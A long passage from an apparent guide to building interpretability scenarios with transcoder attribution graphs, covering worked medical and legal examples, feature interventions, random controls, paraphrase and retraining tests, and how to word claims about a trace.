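The preeclampsia case is a good model for an expert scenario. Lindsey and colleagues described the patient in two sentences, said they could ask about only one other symptom, and had the model complete the words "we should ask whether she's experiencing". Its two most likely completions were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both important signs of preeclampsia.

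The researchers merged several kinds of feature related to preeclampsia into one group. Some responded most strongly to the word itself, some to descriptions of its symptoms, and some to any passage discussing it. Other groups represented the facts in the prompt, such as pregnancy and high blood pressure. In the graph, these groups activated the preeclampsia group, which activated groups for five further signs: visual problems, swelling, haemorrhage, protein in the urine and pain in the upper middle abdomen. The groups for visual problems and protein in the urine then raised the probability of the two leading answers.

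Pregnancy and blood pressure carry more weight in this graph, which is medically reasonable because pain on the upper right side and abnormal liver tests would also fit a gallbladder problem.

The model had activated a separate group of features for that alternative. They represented disorders of the biliary system (the gallbladder and bile ducts), including cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Lindsey and colleagues report that when they suppressed the preeclampsia features to minus two times their normal activity, four of the five groups for further signs fell to zero and the fifth to 37% of its original level, while the biliary group stayed at 98%. The model then asked about "decreased appetite" instead, and in its written rationale it now suggested acute cholecystitis or biliary disease.

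The model's new answer was a sensible question about the other diagnosis in the graph. This is more informative than the loss of the original answer, because disrupting a model's internal activity can easily spoil an answer. The biliary features had hardly changed, so they were probably influencing the original answer too, but less than the preeclampsia features were.

The question is suitable because the model could reach the same answer by two routes, which would produce different graphs. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that if the model had merely repeated associations from medical texts, the edges should run straight from the words in the prompt to "visual disturbances". The indirect route goes through a preeclampsia feature. The prompt never names preeclampsia; if it had, that feature would show only that the model had read the word. A graph can also contain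 both a direct and an indirect route, as the Dallas graph did, so the builder should look for the direct route even after finding the indirect one.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that this one brief case does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. Real cases are often much more ambiguous. They also list the kinds of prompt on which their method usually fails. A builder can use this list to reject or rewrite questions, but the changes suggested in the table do not come from Lindsey and colleagues.

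| Problem with the question | Effect on the graph | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning runs over several paragraphs | No single token carries the decision | Ask for one conclusion |
| The prompt exceeds about 100 tokens | The graph becomes too large and complicated | Cut facts that don't affect the answer |
| The answer takes many internal steps | Errors build up at each step | Ask about one of the steps |
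| The prompt contains obscure names or terms | Error nodes dominate | Use a famous case or a common drug |
| The expert asks why the model did *not* do something | Inactive features are missing | Add a prompt on which the model does it |
| The answer repeats a word from the prompt | An edge links the word to its copy and explains little | Ask for something the prompt doesn't contain |

Most of these changes make the scenario less like the expert's work. A doctor doesn't need help with a textbook case of preeclampsia, and a lawyer's contract is rarely under 100 tokens. Rewriting can also affect how well the model does. Lindsey and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 performed much worse on structured data, like that in electronic health records, than on narrative case reports. The model may therefore do better on a scenario written as a neat story than on the records an expert works with.

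### The output token

A graph explains one token, so the builder has to find the token that settles the model's answer. The preeclampsia prompt makes that token the first one in the response. It allows only one symptom and ends just before naming it, so the model can't start with a list or an introduction. The wording also restricts the possible answers. A similar prompt about a student with a fever ended in "whether she has a", and the model answered "rash". The word "a" made it harder to answer with "seizures" or "confusion", whatever the model had computed about her illness.

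Sometimes tracing a less obvious token is enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually begins refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "I" to study why it refused a request. A bank could do something similar if its model always began rejections with the same word.

The model may settle on an answer well before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended with "rabbit". Changing those features affected the final word only when the researchers changed them at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for a different word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Similarly, the word "decline" in a credit memo could depend on features active at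 the end of the customer's file. The builder should check earlier positions in the graph, including line breaks and full stops, where models often store important information.

The builder can also trace an answer the model didn't give, because, as Decode Research notes, circuit-tracer now accepts any token as a starting point. If a model recommends "approve" but a banker expected "deny", the builder can trace "deny" to see what supported it.

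### A sensible question that the graph couldn't explain

Lindsey and colleagues also describe a 45-year-old man with a month of worsening fatigue and breathlessness. He has to rest after climbing stairs, and his ankles are a bit swollen by evening. When prompted for a single question to put to him, the model gave one about whether he had chest pain. Its written rationale was that his symptoms suggested heart failure, and that chest pain would raise the suspicion of something more acute and possibly life-threatening.

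The graph for "chest" contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. As expected, the heart-failure features received input from the ankle swelling and the breathlessness. The features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms, so it was unclear what had activated them.

Asking about chest pain is a good choice here because it helps distinguish the two conditions, since acute coronary syndrome more typically causes sudden or severe pain. But the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had weighed this difference, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced its choice. The model's written rationale relies on that danger, so they couldn't use the graph to confirm the reason a doctor would find most convincing.

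A comparison prompt might narrow the possibilities. The builder could remove the swelling and breathlessness, leaving a tired 45-year-old man. If the model still produced a question about chest pain, it might do so for most middle-aged men, whatever their symptoms. If it produced a different question, the symptoms mattered, though the builder still wouldn't know whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

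### Comparison prompts

A comparison prompt can provide both a check on the first graph and features for an experiment, as it did in the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" and computed a second graph. It had the same structure, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

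Comparisons work best when the substitute is the same kind of thing as the original. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in a place that was not a US state, they had to inject features more strongly than in their other swaps. Even with a good substitute, the builder shouldn't expect all the features to carry over. Birardi and Paulo (2025) found in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that features in early layers transferred between such prompts much more reliably than features in late layers, many of which promote one particular answer.

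### An illustration: a contract signed in Dallas

The scenario below is a design without any trace results. It adapts the Dallas example to a question that a lawyer might ask, namely how long a client has to sue for breach of contract. The prompt could read:

"Two companies signed a written consulting agreement in Dallas. Under that state's law, the number of years a party has to sue for breach, written as a word, is"

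The scenario assumes general periods of four years in Texas, ten in Illinois and six in New York. A lawyer should check each period and its exceptions against the current statute before anyone publishes the scenario.

The prompt doesn't name Texas, so the model has to supply it. The prompt specifies the state's law because the place of signing doesn't always determine which law governs a contract. The agreement is for consulting because most American states have a separate four-year period for sales of goods, so "four" could be right in every city if the agreement were a sale. The answer has to be a word rather than a numeral because some models split "10" into two tokens, and a graph for the first token, "1", could equally be about 12 or 15 years.

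The builder should write down her predictions before computing a graph:

| City in the prompt | Expected answer | Expected feature group | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | four | Texas | The scenario itself |
| Chicago | ten | Illinois | A different state with a different period |
| New York | six | New York State | A second different state |
| Houston | four | Texas | A different city in the same state |

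New York is a weak test of the intermediate step because the city and the state share a name, so a "New York" feature at the end of the prompt might represent either. Buffalo would be a useful addition, since the model would have to supply the state.

She should also predict the results of the swaps. If the model identifies the state before answering, replacing the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the Illinois features from the Chicago prompt should change "four" to "ten", and using the New York State features should change it to "six". Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for Texas law and government in the original capitals graph, although that question wasn't about law. If the builder's model has a similar feature, it should matter more here.

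Without written predictions, almost any graph can seem to make sense afterwards. A builder who finds a "commercial disputes" feature but no Texas feature could easily persuade herself that she had expected this. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of interventions, but they did not formally register their hypotheses in advance. Recording predictions in a dated file would improve on this and take little effort.

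### If the city makes no difference

Suppose the model also answers "four" for Chicago. Its answer for Dallas may then have been right only because it gives "four" for every contract. The Chicago graph could help distinguish two explanations. If Illinois features are absent and the support for "four" comes mostly from words like "contract" and "years", the model is probably giving a default answer. If Illinois features are active but contribute little to the output, the model may have identified the state but lack its limitation period. A lawyer could address the second problem by putting the statute in the prompt, but this might not help with the first. The absence of Illinois features is only weak evidence of a default answer, though, because error nodes could hide the Illinois step.

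*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a default answer of this kind, a wrong answer to a maths problem, which it analyses with a different type of attribution graph. The model's preference for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from internal biases, especially through the marker that begins every text, and the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little.

A default can also coexist with a more specific route. Lindsey and colleagues traced a cooking answer from the model that added 9-1-1 reminders. Other researchers had trained this model to put chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Most of the support came from general cooking features that promoted chocolate directly. The features for the biases contributed only weakly, but suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". Similarly, a weak Texas route could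 decide between "four" and "six" even if most of the support for "four" came from a default.

The builder should record the probabilities as well as the top answer. If the probability of "four" falls from 90% in the Dallas prompt to 50% in the Chicago prompt, and that of "ten" rises from 1% to 40%, the city clearly matters, even though the top answer is the same.

If all four answers are right, the default explanation fails, but the model might still have learned a link between each city and its number without using the state. Testing that requires the graphs and swaps. The Houston prompt shows that an unchanged answer can also be correct, so the tool shouldn't lead users to expect that a good model changes its answer whenever a fact changes.

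### How many attempts lie behind a gallery

Lindsey and colleagues report a success rate of about a quarter. At that rate, a builder who wants 12 good scenarios would need 12 / 0.25 = 48 attempts on average, and anything from about 36 to 60 would be unsurprising. The rate is a rough estimate and comes from the method's developers, so a bank's team working with its own documents might well do worse.

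A user who sees only the 12 successes will overestimate how often tracing works. She may also think the model reasons more neatly than it does, because people tend to find a graph satisfying when it resembles their own reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues observe that on medical questions the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some clinically sounder than others. In one of their cases, a woman had a sudden severe headache at the gym. The model sensibly asked about neck stiffness, which can indicate bleeding around the brain, but features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not particularly likely. Someone choosing examples for clarity would probably leave that graph out. The researchers call their published cases "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools".

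Automation makes it more efficient to find scenarios, but a gallery of 12 might then have been chosen from 1,000 attempts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a system that labelled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia prompts and then had a language model flag the interesting ones for human review. The same paper also sets a good example by reporting a total, which lets readers judge how typical a success is. On a set of questions about capitals, its system found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

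A tool should therefore publish the number of prompts its builders tried, with the reasons for the failures. For a gallery of legal scenarios, the record might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Included in the gallery | 12 |
| Error nodes dominated the graph | 13 |
| The graph only linked the answer to a word in the prompt | 11 |
| The model gave the wrong answer | 7 |
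| An intervention contradicted the graph | 5 |
| Total | 48 |

Each rewording of a prompt should count as an attempt. If the builder rewrote the contract prompt nine times before a Texas feature appeared, it would be misleading to report one success in one attempt. The reasons for the failures could also be useful to a lawyer. In this example, 11 failures came from questions whose answer was already in the prompt, which suggests that the tool would be little help in finding a clause in a long agreement.

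The gallery should include some of the failures. The chest-pain case would be a good choice because the answer is sensible and the rationale is convincing, but the graph doesn't establish why the model chose that answer. Anthropic set a useful precedent by publishing graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed when it released its tracing tools.

Users should also be able to enter their own prompts, as Neuronpedia already allows for a few small models. Even an honest record covers only the builder's questions, and a tax lawyer wants to know whether tracing works on tax questions.

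Beginners will probably learn more if they start with curated scenarios. A beginner who enters her own prompt gets a dense graph with rough labels or none, and may learn only that the subject is confusing. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, someone with training can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, but that the overall picture usually takes one to two hours. Few lawyers have the training or the time. Users should still be able to try their own prompts, because they also need to find out how often the method fails on questions like theirs.

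A middle option is to let users change one part of a curated scenario. In the contract example, a user could replace Dallas with any American city. Many of the existing labels would still apply, and the builder could check the correct answer for each state in advance. Some cities would probably produce wrong answers or unreadable graphs, and the tool should show those results too.

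## Testing a trace, and what each result allows one to say

A scenario can misdescribe the original model even if its graph is tidy, its scores are respectable and its labels make sense, because the graph describes the replacement model. A builder has to run experiments to find out whether the original model works the same way. The builder can change features in the original model, compare the effects with those of random changes, reword the prompt, and retrain the transcoder. Agreement in any of these tests can be weaker evidence than it seems, so each test needs a control.

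### Suppressing and swapping features

In the Dallas graph, the routes through Texas and through "say a capital" meet at "say Austin". If the original model works this way, blocking one route should leave the other intact.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed the Texas features. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The route that was not suppressed serves as a control, because a change that damaged the model generally would probably have weakened both routes.

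The swap is a stricter test because it requires predicting a particular new answer. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the model's output to "Sacramento". This suggests that the original model can work out a capital from the U.S. state represented at that point in its computation.

The result of a swap can still be misleading. Texts about California often mention Sacramento, so the injected features might promote that word whatever the question is. A builder can check by making the same swap when asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features supply a state to the rest of the computation, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles. If the model answers "Sacramento" again, the features are only promoting that word. A similar check is possible in the contract scenario, where the Illinois features should change "four" years to "ten"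 but have a quite different effect on a question about the state's capital.

### Agreement that the method guarantees

A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, so researchers have to decide where to change it. *Circuit Tracing* uses a procedure called *constrained patching*. The researchers choose a range of layers and calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the feature's contribution were changed. They then hold the outputs at those values, keep the attention patterns fixed, and let the original model run normally from the end of the range.

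This procedure makes some predictions come true automatically. In the earlier worked example, an invented Texas feature supplied 1.5 of the 2.2 units of input to "say Austin". Setting the Texas feature to zero lowers that input to 0.7, because the researchers measure the input with the same encoder weights and fixed attention that they used to calculate the edge. *Circuit Tracing* describes such direct effects as "nearly forced to be confirmed", and they are certain if the range ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input. A tool that reported "Suppressing Texas cut 'say Austin' by 68%, as predicted" would only be repeating the arithmetic behind the edge.

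The effects further along are a real test. The "say Austin" feature exists only in the transcoder, which imitates the original model's MLP layers. Suppose one of those layers actually writes "Austin" in response to Dallas, but the transcoder has learned to write it in response to Texas. The transcoder could still reproduce the layer's output accurately if its training text rarely mentioned one without the other. Suppressing the Texas features would then lower the measured activity of "say Austin", but the original layer would still write "Austin" and the answer wouldn't change.

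Lindsey and colleagues call this problem "mechanistic unfaithfulness", meaning that the graph contains a chain of effects that doesn't exist in the original model. Accurate reconstruction can't rule it out, because a transcoder with no error on its training text might still have learned a different function from the model's. They therefore treat effects on the original model's output as the most important evidence, and a tool should do the same.

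*Circuit Tracing* also reports a broader test, in which the researchers suppressed every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and recorded the effects on later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. That is fairly high, though some of it probably comes from the guaranteed direct effects.

A harder test compared the whole internal state of the local replacement model with that of the original after the same disturbance. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Short links in a trace are therefore more trustworthy than long ones. For example, it is safer to conclude that a blood pressure reading activated a nearby "high blood pressure" feature than that it drove a recommendation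 through five intermediate steps.

### Why strong interventions prove less

Setting the Texas feature to zero removes its contribution of 1.5, so the input to "say Austin" falls from 2.2 to 0.7. A prompt that differed only in lacking Texas would also leave the input at 0.7. Setting the feature to minus one times its normal activity subtracts another 1.5, which takes the input to −0.8. The absence of Texas would not produce this state, so the model's behaviour in it is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

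Researchers use strong interventions because mild ones often do too little. *Circuit Tracing* describes its choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features to negative values or inject new ones well above their typical activity. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so they have to exaggerate the change to that part to make up for the parts they missed. This is plausible, but they would also need strong interventions if the features played only a minor role.

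The addition example shows how easy it is to read too much into a striking result. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in the problem 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Both results support the broad conclusion that these features affect the last digit, but the match between 98 and the 9 plus 9 explanation may be a coincidence.

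The experimenter also chooses the range of layers. The researchers typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, so the reported effect is larger than a typical one. A builder can avoid this by using a different prompt, such as the one about Oakland, to choose the strength and the layers, then keeping them fixed for the scenario.

She should also publish results at several suppression strengths. In the acronym example from *Circuit Tracing*, suppressing a one-feature group for saying "A" had a minor effect at minus one times its normal activity and a visible one at minus five. An effect that grows steadily as suppression increases from zero is more convincing than one that appears only at minus five.

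Older research on circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a given task, had the same problem. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which such suppression experiments vary and reports that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to them. It examines circuits made of attention heads, so its scores don't carry over to transcoder graphs. But anyone who suppresses a feature still has to decide what to put in its place, and "we suppressed Texas and the answer changed" is incomplete without stating the replacement.

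### Random features and random paths

The builder also needs to know how often a random change of the same size affects the answer as much as suppressing the chosen features does.

She could draw 99 random groups from the features that are active on the prompt, each with as many features as the Texas group, in the same layers and at the same positions. She would then suppress each group, scaling the intervention so that it changes the residual stream by the same amount as suppressing the Texas group, and record how much the probability of "Austin" falls. If no random group lowers it as much as the Texas group does, the Texas group ranks first of 100, which would happen by chance 1% of the time. If 19 random groups lower it at least as much, that chance is 20%, and the result gives the trace little support.

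Matching the comparison features to the chosen group by activation strength matters more than the number of draws. Strongly active features usually have larger effects, so a comparison with weakly active ones would make almost any chosen group look important.

Random groups test whether the features matter, but not whether they act in the order the graph shows. To test the order, the builder can suppress the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their normal activity. If Dallas acts partly through Texas, this should restore some of the lost probability of "Austin", but not all of it, because the shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" remains blocked. Holding a random feature from the same layer at its normal activity should restore much less. This comparison with random paths is worth running for any scenario whose explanation depends on an intermediate step.

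There is some evidence that graphs pass such comparisons. *Circuit Tracing* found on its 20 prompts that a feature's total influence in the graph predicted the effect of suppressing that feature better than either its activity or its direct edge to the output did. The multi-step paths therefore add predictive information.

The best-controlled experiments were done on an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced it with transcoders and compared three ways of choosing which features to change: using the graph, taking the target feature alone, and taking features that tend to be active together. When each method was allowed the same number of changes, the graph's features corrected the model's ingrained colour choices more often than the target feature alone, and ruined the object less often than the co-active features. People judged the images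 without knowing which intervention had produced them.

Mazur and colleagues also report that they inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. Their results are directly relevant to transcoder graphs, although an image model may differ from a language model answering a legal question.

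### When random features pass the tests

A more worrying result concerns sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual tests can distinguish learned features from random ones. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3 8B in the normal way, and trained others in which random numbers largely determined either what each feature responded to or the direction it added to the output.

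The crippled versions did surprisingly well:

| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model use a feature's label to predict which texts activate it? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Does a single feature identify a concept, such as a profession? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can one edit a single fact by changing features? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test, which resembles the Dallas swap, transfers features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. If near-random features can pass this test, a successful swap doesn't show that the features are the units the model uses.

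The closest match came from a "near-random" baseline that still had a lot of room to learn. Each output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every concept is nearly at right angles to a random direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training evidently does add something, but less than one would infer from the high scores of trained autoencoders.

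The editing test also had an advantage over the Dallas swap because it used a filter trained to find the best features to transfer, out of tens of thousands. Lindsey and colleagues chose the features for the Dallas swap from labels and graphs, which gives random features less chance to succeed.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting autoencoders themselves. They did not test transcoders, and they say the numerical gaps may not be the same for them. But for transcoders too, a good label score and a successful edit are weak evidence until someone has run the same test on random features.

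*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a control that a tracing team could use. The control shuffles a trained autoencoder's output directions among its features, so that each feature responds to the same texts as before but adds another feature's direction. If this shuffled version passes a test, the test cannot be measuring whether features do what their labels suggest.

### Rewording the prompt

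Each graph covers one prompt, so a tool's builder has to repeat the trace on other wordings before claiming to explain how a model answers that kind of question.

For the contract scenario, she might write 20 paraphrases that keep the city, the type of contract and the question. For example, she could change "Two companies signed a written consulting agreement in Dallas" to "The parties executed their consulting contract in Dallas". She should write them all before looking at any of their graphs. She also needs a fixed rule for counting a path as present. The rule could be that a Texas group must receive input from the city and supply at least 5% of the influence on the answer.

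The rule should refer to groups of features, because individual features often change with the wording. *Circuit Tracing* reports that its researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A builder who insisted on the same numbered feature would reject many paths that are really the same. But if anything vaguely southern counted as "Texas", the builder would find the path everywhere. It helps if the person who labels the features doesn't know which city the prompt names.

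Suppose the path appears in 14 of the 20 paraphrases. The rate is 70%, but 20 is a small sample, so the tool should also report a 95% interval. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of paraphrases and z = 1.96. For 14 of 20 it runs from about 48% to 85%.

| Paraphrases with the path | Rate | 95% interval |
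|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

Even if the path appears in all 20 paraphrases, it could still be absent one time in seven. The interval also assumes that the paraphrases are independent examples of the wordings the user cares about. Five sentences with four trivial variations each contain much less information than 20 different sentences. Testing more paraphrases about limitation periods would not justify a conclusion about other topics, such as bail.

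The control is a set of prompts where the path should be missing. The builder could keep Dallas as the place of signing but specify that New York law governs the contract. Texas features would probably be active, since Dallas is in the prompt, but they shouldn't support the answer. If her rule finds a Texas path in 12 of 20 such prompts, finding one in 14 of 20 prompts from the real scenario is very weak evidence that the model relies on it there.

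Research on other kinds of circuit gives reason to expect failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. Two of the circuits failed even on harmless inputs from the task they were supposed to explain. An average would have hidden this, so a tool should show both the six paraphrases that failed and the 14 that succeeded. A lawyer may recognise what the failures have in common, such as an unusual word for "sue".

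*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that small changes in the input data or a method's settings could produce vastly different circuits, and recommends that researchers routinely report stability. Part of the instability came from fast approximations, which matter less here because a transcoder graph's edges are exact for the local replacement model. But a component's effect also varied greatly between inputs when the researchers measured it exactly, and transcoders don't obviously prevent that.

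### Training the transcoder again

Training a transcoder starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed may lead to different features. If the Texas step appears with one seed but not with another, it may be an accident of how the transcoder divided up the model's activity.

Here too the best evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in what they responded to and in what they added to the output. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the small model, each with a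 different seed, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

Many unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match under the other seed had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A legal tool built on the second autoencoder would have lacked this feature, even though the language model was the same.

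In the method's defence, the missing features may not matter much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output, while each unstable feature has little effect by itself. Unstable features also tend to reflect recurring structure that each autoencoder divides differently, as two maps might draw different district boundaries across the same city. If this holds for transcoders, a group of related features should be more reproducible than any of its members, which would favour tools that show groups.

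Applying the 30% figure to transcoders would be unwise, because the overlap varies even among autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older training method than with a popular newer one, and less overlap in larger autoencoders. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared. The features of transcoders probably depend on the seed to some extent too, and how much they do needs to be measured for each transcoder.

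To run the test, the builder trains a second transcoder on the same model with a new seed and computes the graph again. Someone who hasn't seen the first graph labels the features. The builder then applies her rule for finding the Texas path and repeats the swap with the new features. The two sets of features don't have to match. If both transcoders yield a Texas group, and swapping in either one's Illinois features changes "four" to "ten", the step doesn't depend on one way of dividing up the model's activity.

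Agreement can mislead too, because two transcoders with the same design and training text probably miss some of the same concepts. A concept that was rare in that text, for example, may be missing from both. Disagreement is also ambiguous, since the second transcoder may have failed to learn a feature that the first one learned.

A team that can't do a second training run can use a rougher test, which is to trace the same prompt with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Both types already exist for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. If the Texas step appears in both graphs, that is encouraging. If it appears in only one, the difference in transcoder design could be the reason.

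### Incompatible explanations of one network

Even when a trace passes all these tests, other traces may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

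A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. These procedures have different intermediate steps but always give the same output.

Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate procedures on the XOR network, and it appeared to implement both perfectly. The test required that changing an intermediate step in the procedure always give the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. Each procedure also fitted in several places in the network. When they started from the network instead, they found many small parts that could compute XOR unaided, and several valid interpretations of each part.

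Niels and Iván describe a related problem in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. A circuit can pass formal tests of being faithful, complete and minimal, yet contain a smaller circuit that also passes them. Passing the minimality test therefore doesn't guarantee that nothing simpler would do.

It is debatable how far this applies to transcoder graphs. The XOR study interpreted the raw neurons of tiny networks and allowed any mapping between neurons and concepts. A transcoder removes much of that freedom because it fixes the features in advance and a formula determines the edges, so two analysts with the same transcoder and prompt will compute the same graph. But analysts still choose which transcoder to use, how to label the features and how to group them.

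Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need only predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Two incompatible explanations could both meet that standard. The standard would satisfy a banker who wants to know which change to an application would alter the recommendation. It is less satisfactory for a tool that gives a lawyer the explanation "the model first identified the state, then recalled its limitation period", because that sentence describes the steps themselves. The tool's builder can defend it only against the alternatives they have tested, such as a default answer or a direct link from the city.

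### What a tool can say

The wording of a claim should match the kind of evidence behind it. In the table, the Dallas results come from Lindsey and colleagues, while the figures for random groups, paraphrases and a second transcoder are invented.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Labelled features were active | "Features that we label 'Texas' were active when the model answered." |
| They contributed in the replacement model | "In a simplified copy of the model, these features supported the answer 'Austin'." |
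| Suppressing them changed the original model's output | "When we suppressed these features in the model itself, its answer changed." |
| Random groups had smaller effects | "None of 99 comparable random changes had as large an effect." |
| A swap produced the predicted answer | "When we replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered 'Sacramento'." |
| The pattern held across a stated set of prompts | "We found this step in 14 of 20 rewordings (70%; 95% interval 48% to 85%)." |
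| A second transcoder gave the same step | "A separately trained transcoder also showed a Texas step." |

The evidence doesn't always accumulate from the top row down. A step might appear in 19 of 20 paraphrases even though nobody has intervened on it. The tool can then report that the pattern is common, but not that it affects the model's answers. Many public graphs support only the claims in the first two rows.

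No combination of rows justifies saying "this is the whole reason". Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Interventions can't show that a trace is complete, because their effects aren't shares of a total. Suppose that suppressing the Texas features lowers the probability of "Austin" from 90% to 20%, and suppressing "say a capital" lowers it from 90% to 10%. The falls of 70 and 80 points add up to more than the original 90, because the answer depends on both groups at once. Conversely, if the shortcut from Dallas is strong enough to produce "Austin" alone, suppressing the Texas features might change nothing, even though they normally contribute.

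The tests also don't support the conclusion that the answer is right, because they only check whether the trace matches the model's computation. In the swap, the model appears to have used the same mechanism to name Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas, which is false.

### Why a missing feature proves little

If no postcode feature appears in the trace, a bank still can't say that its model did not use the applicant's postcode. The error nodes are one reason, but there are others.

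The transcoder may never have learned the feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. They nevertheless accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models and transcoders may behave differently, but the result is troubling for professional uses, where the concept that matters is often rare.

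A general feature can also have gaps. *Circuit Tracing* describes how more specific features can take over some of its cases, leaving a feature for something like "US cities except for New York and Los Angeles". An analyst who checked that feature on a prompt about New York would find it inactive and might wrongly conclude that the city played no part in the model's answer.

The factor may instead have worked through attention, which the graph holds fixed. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect it mainly affected where the model attended. A postcode could likewise determine which part of an application the model drew on, while the graph showed little influence from it on the decision.

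Interventions don't close these gaps, because nobody can suppress a feature that the transcoder lacks. Changing the prompt is a better test. The bank can change only the postcode in a set of applications and record whether the recommendation changes. If it changes in even a few, the postcode matters, whatever the trace contains. If it changes in none of 100 independently chosen applications, the true rate for similar applications and postcodes is probably below about 3% (the 95% upper limit). The bank could then say, "Changing the postcode did not change the recommendation in any of 100 test applications." It would still need to check for smaller shifts in the model's probabilities and for other facts in the file that could reveal where the applicant lives, such as the name of a school.

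## Showing the trace to people outside machine learning

Before a doctor sees a trace, its builder prunes the graph, labels the features, merges them into groups, draws arrows between the groups and often writes a summary. Each step makes the trace easier to read but removes something the doctor could have used to question it. The summary can also add claims that the graph doesn't support.

### From the raw graph to the screen

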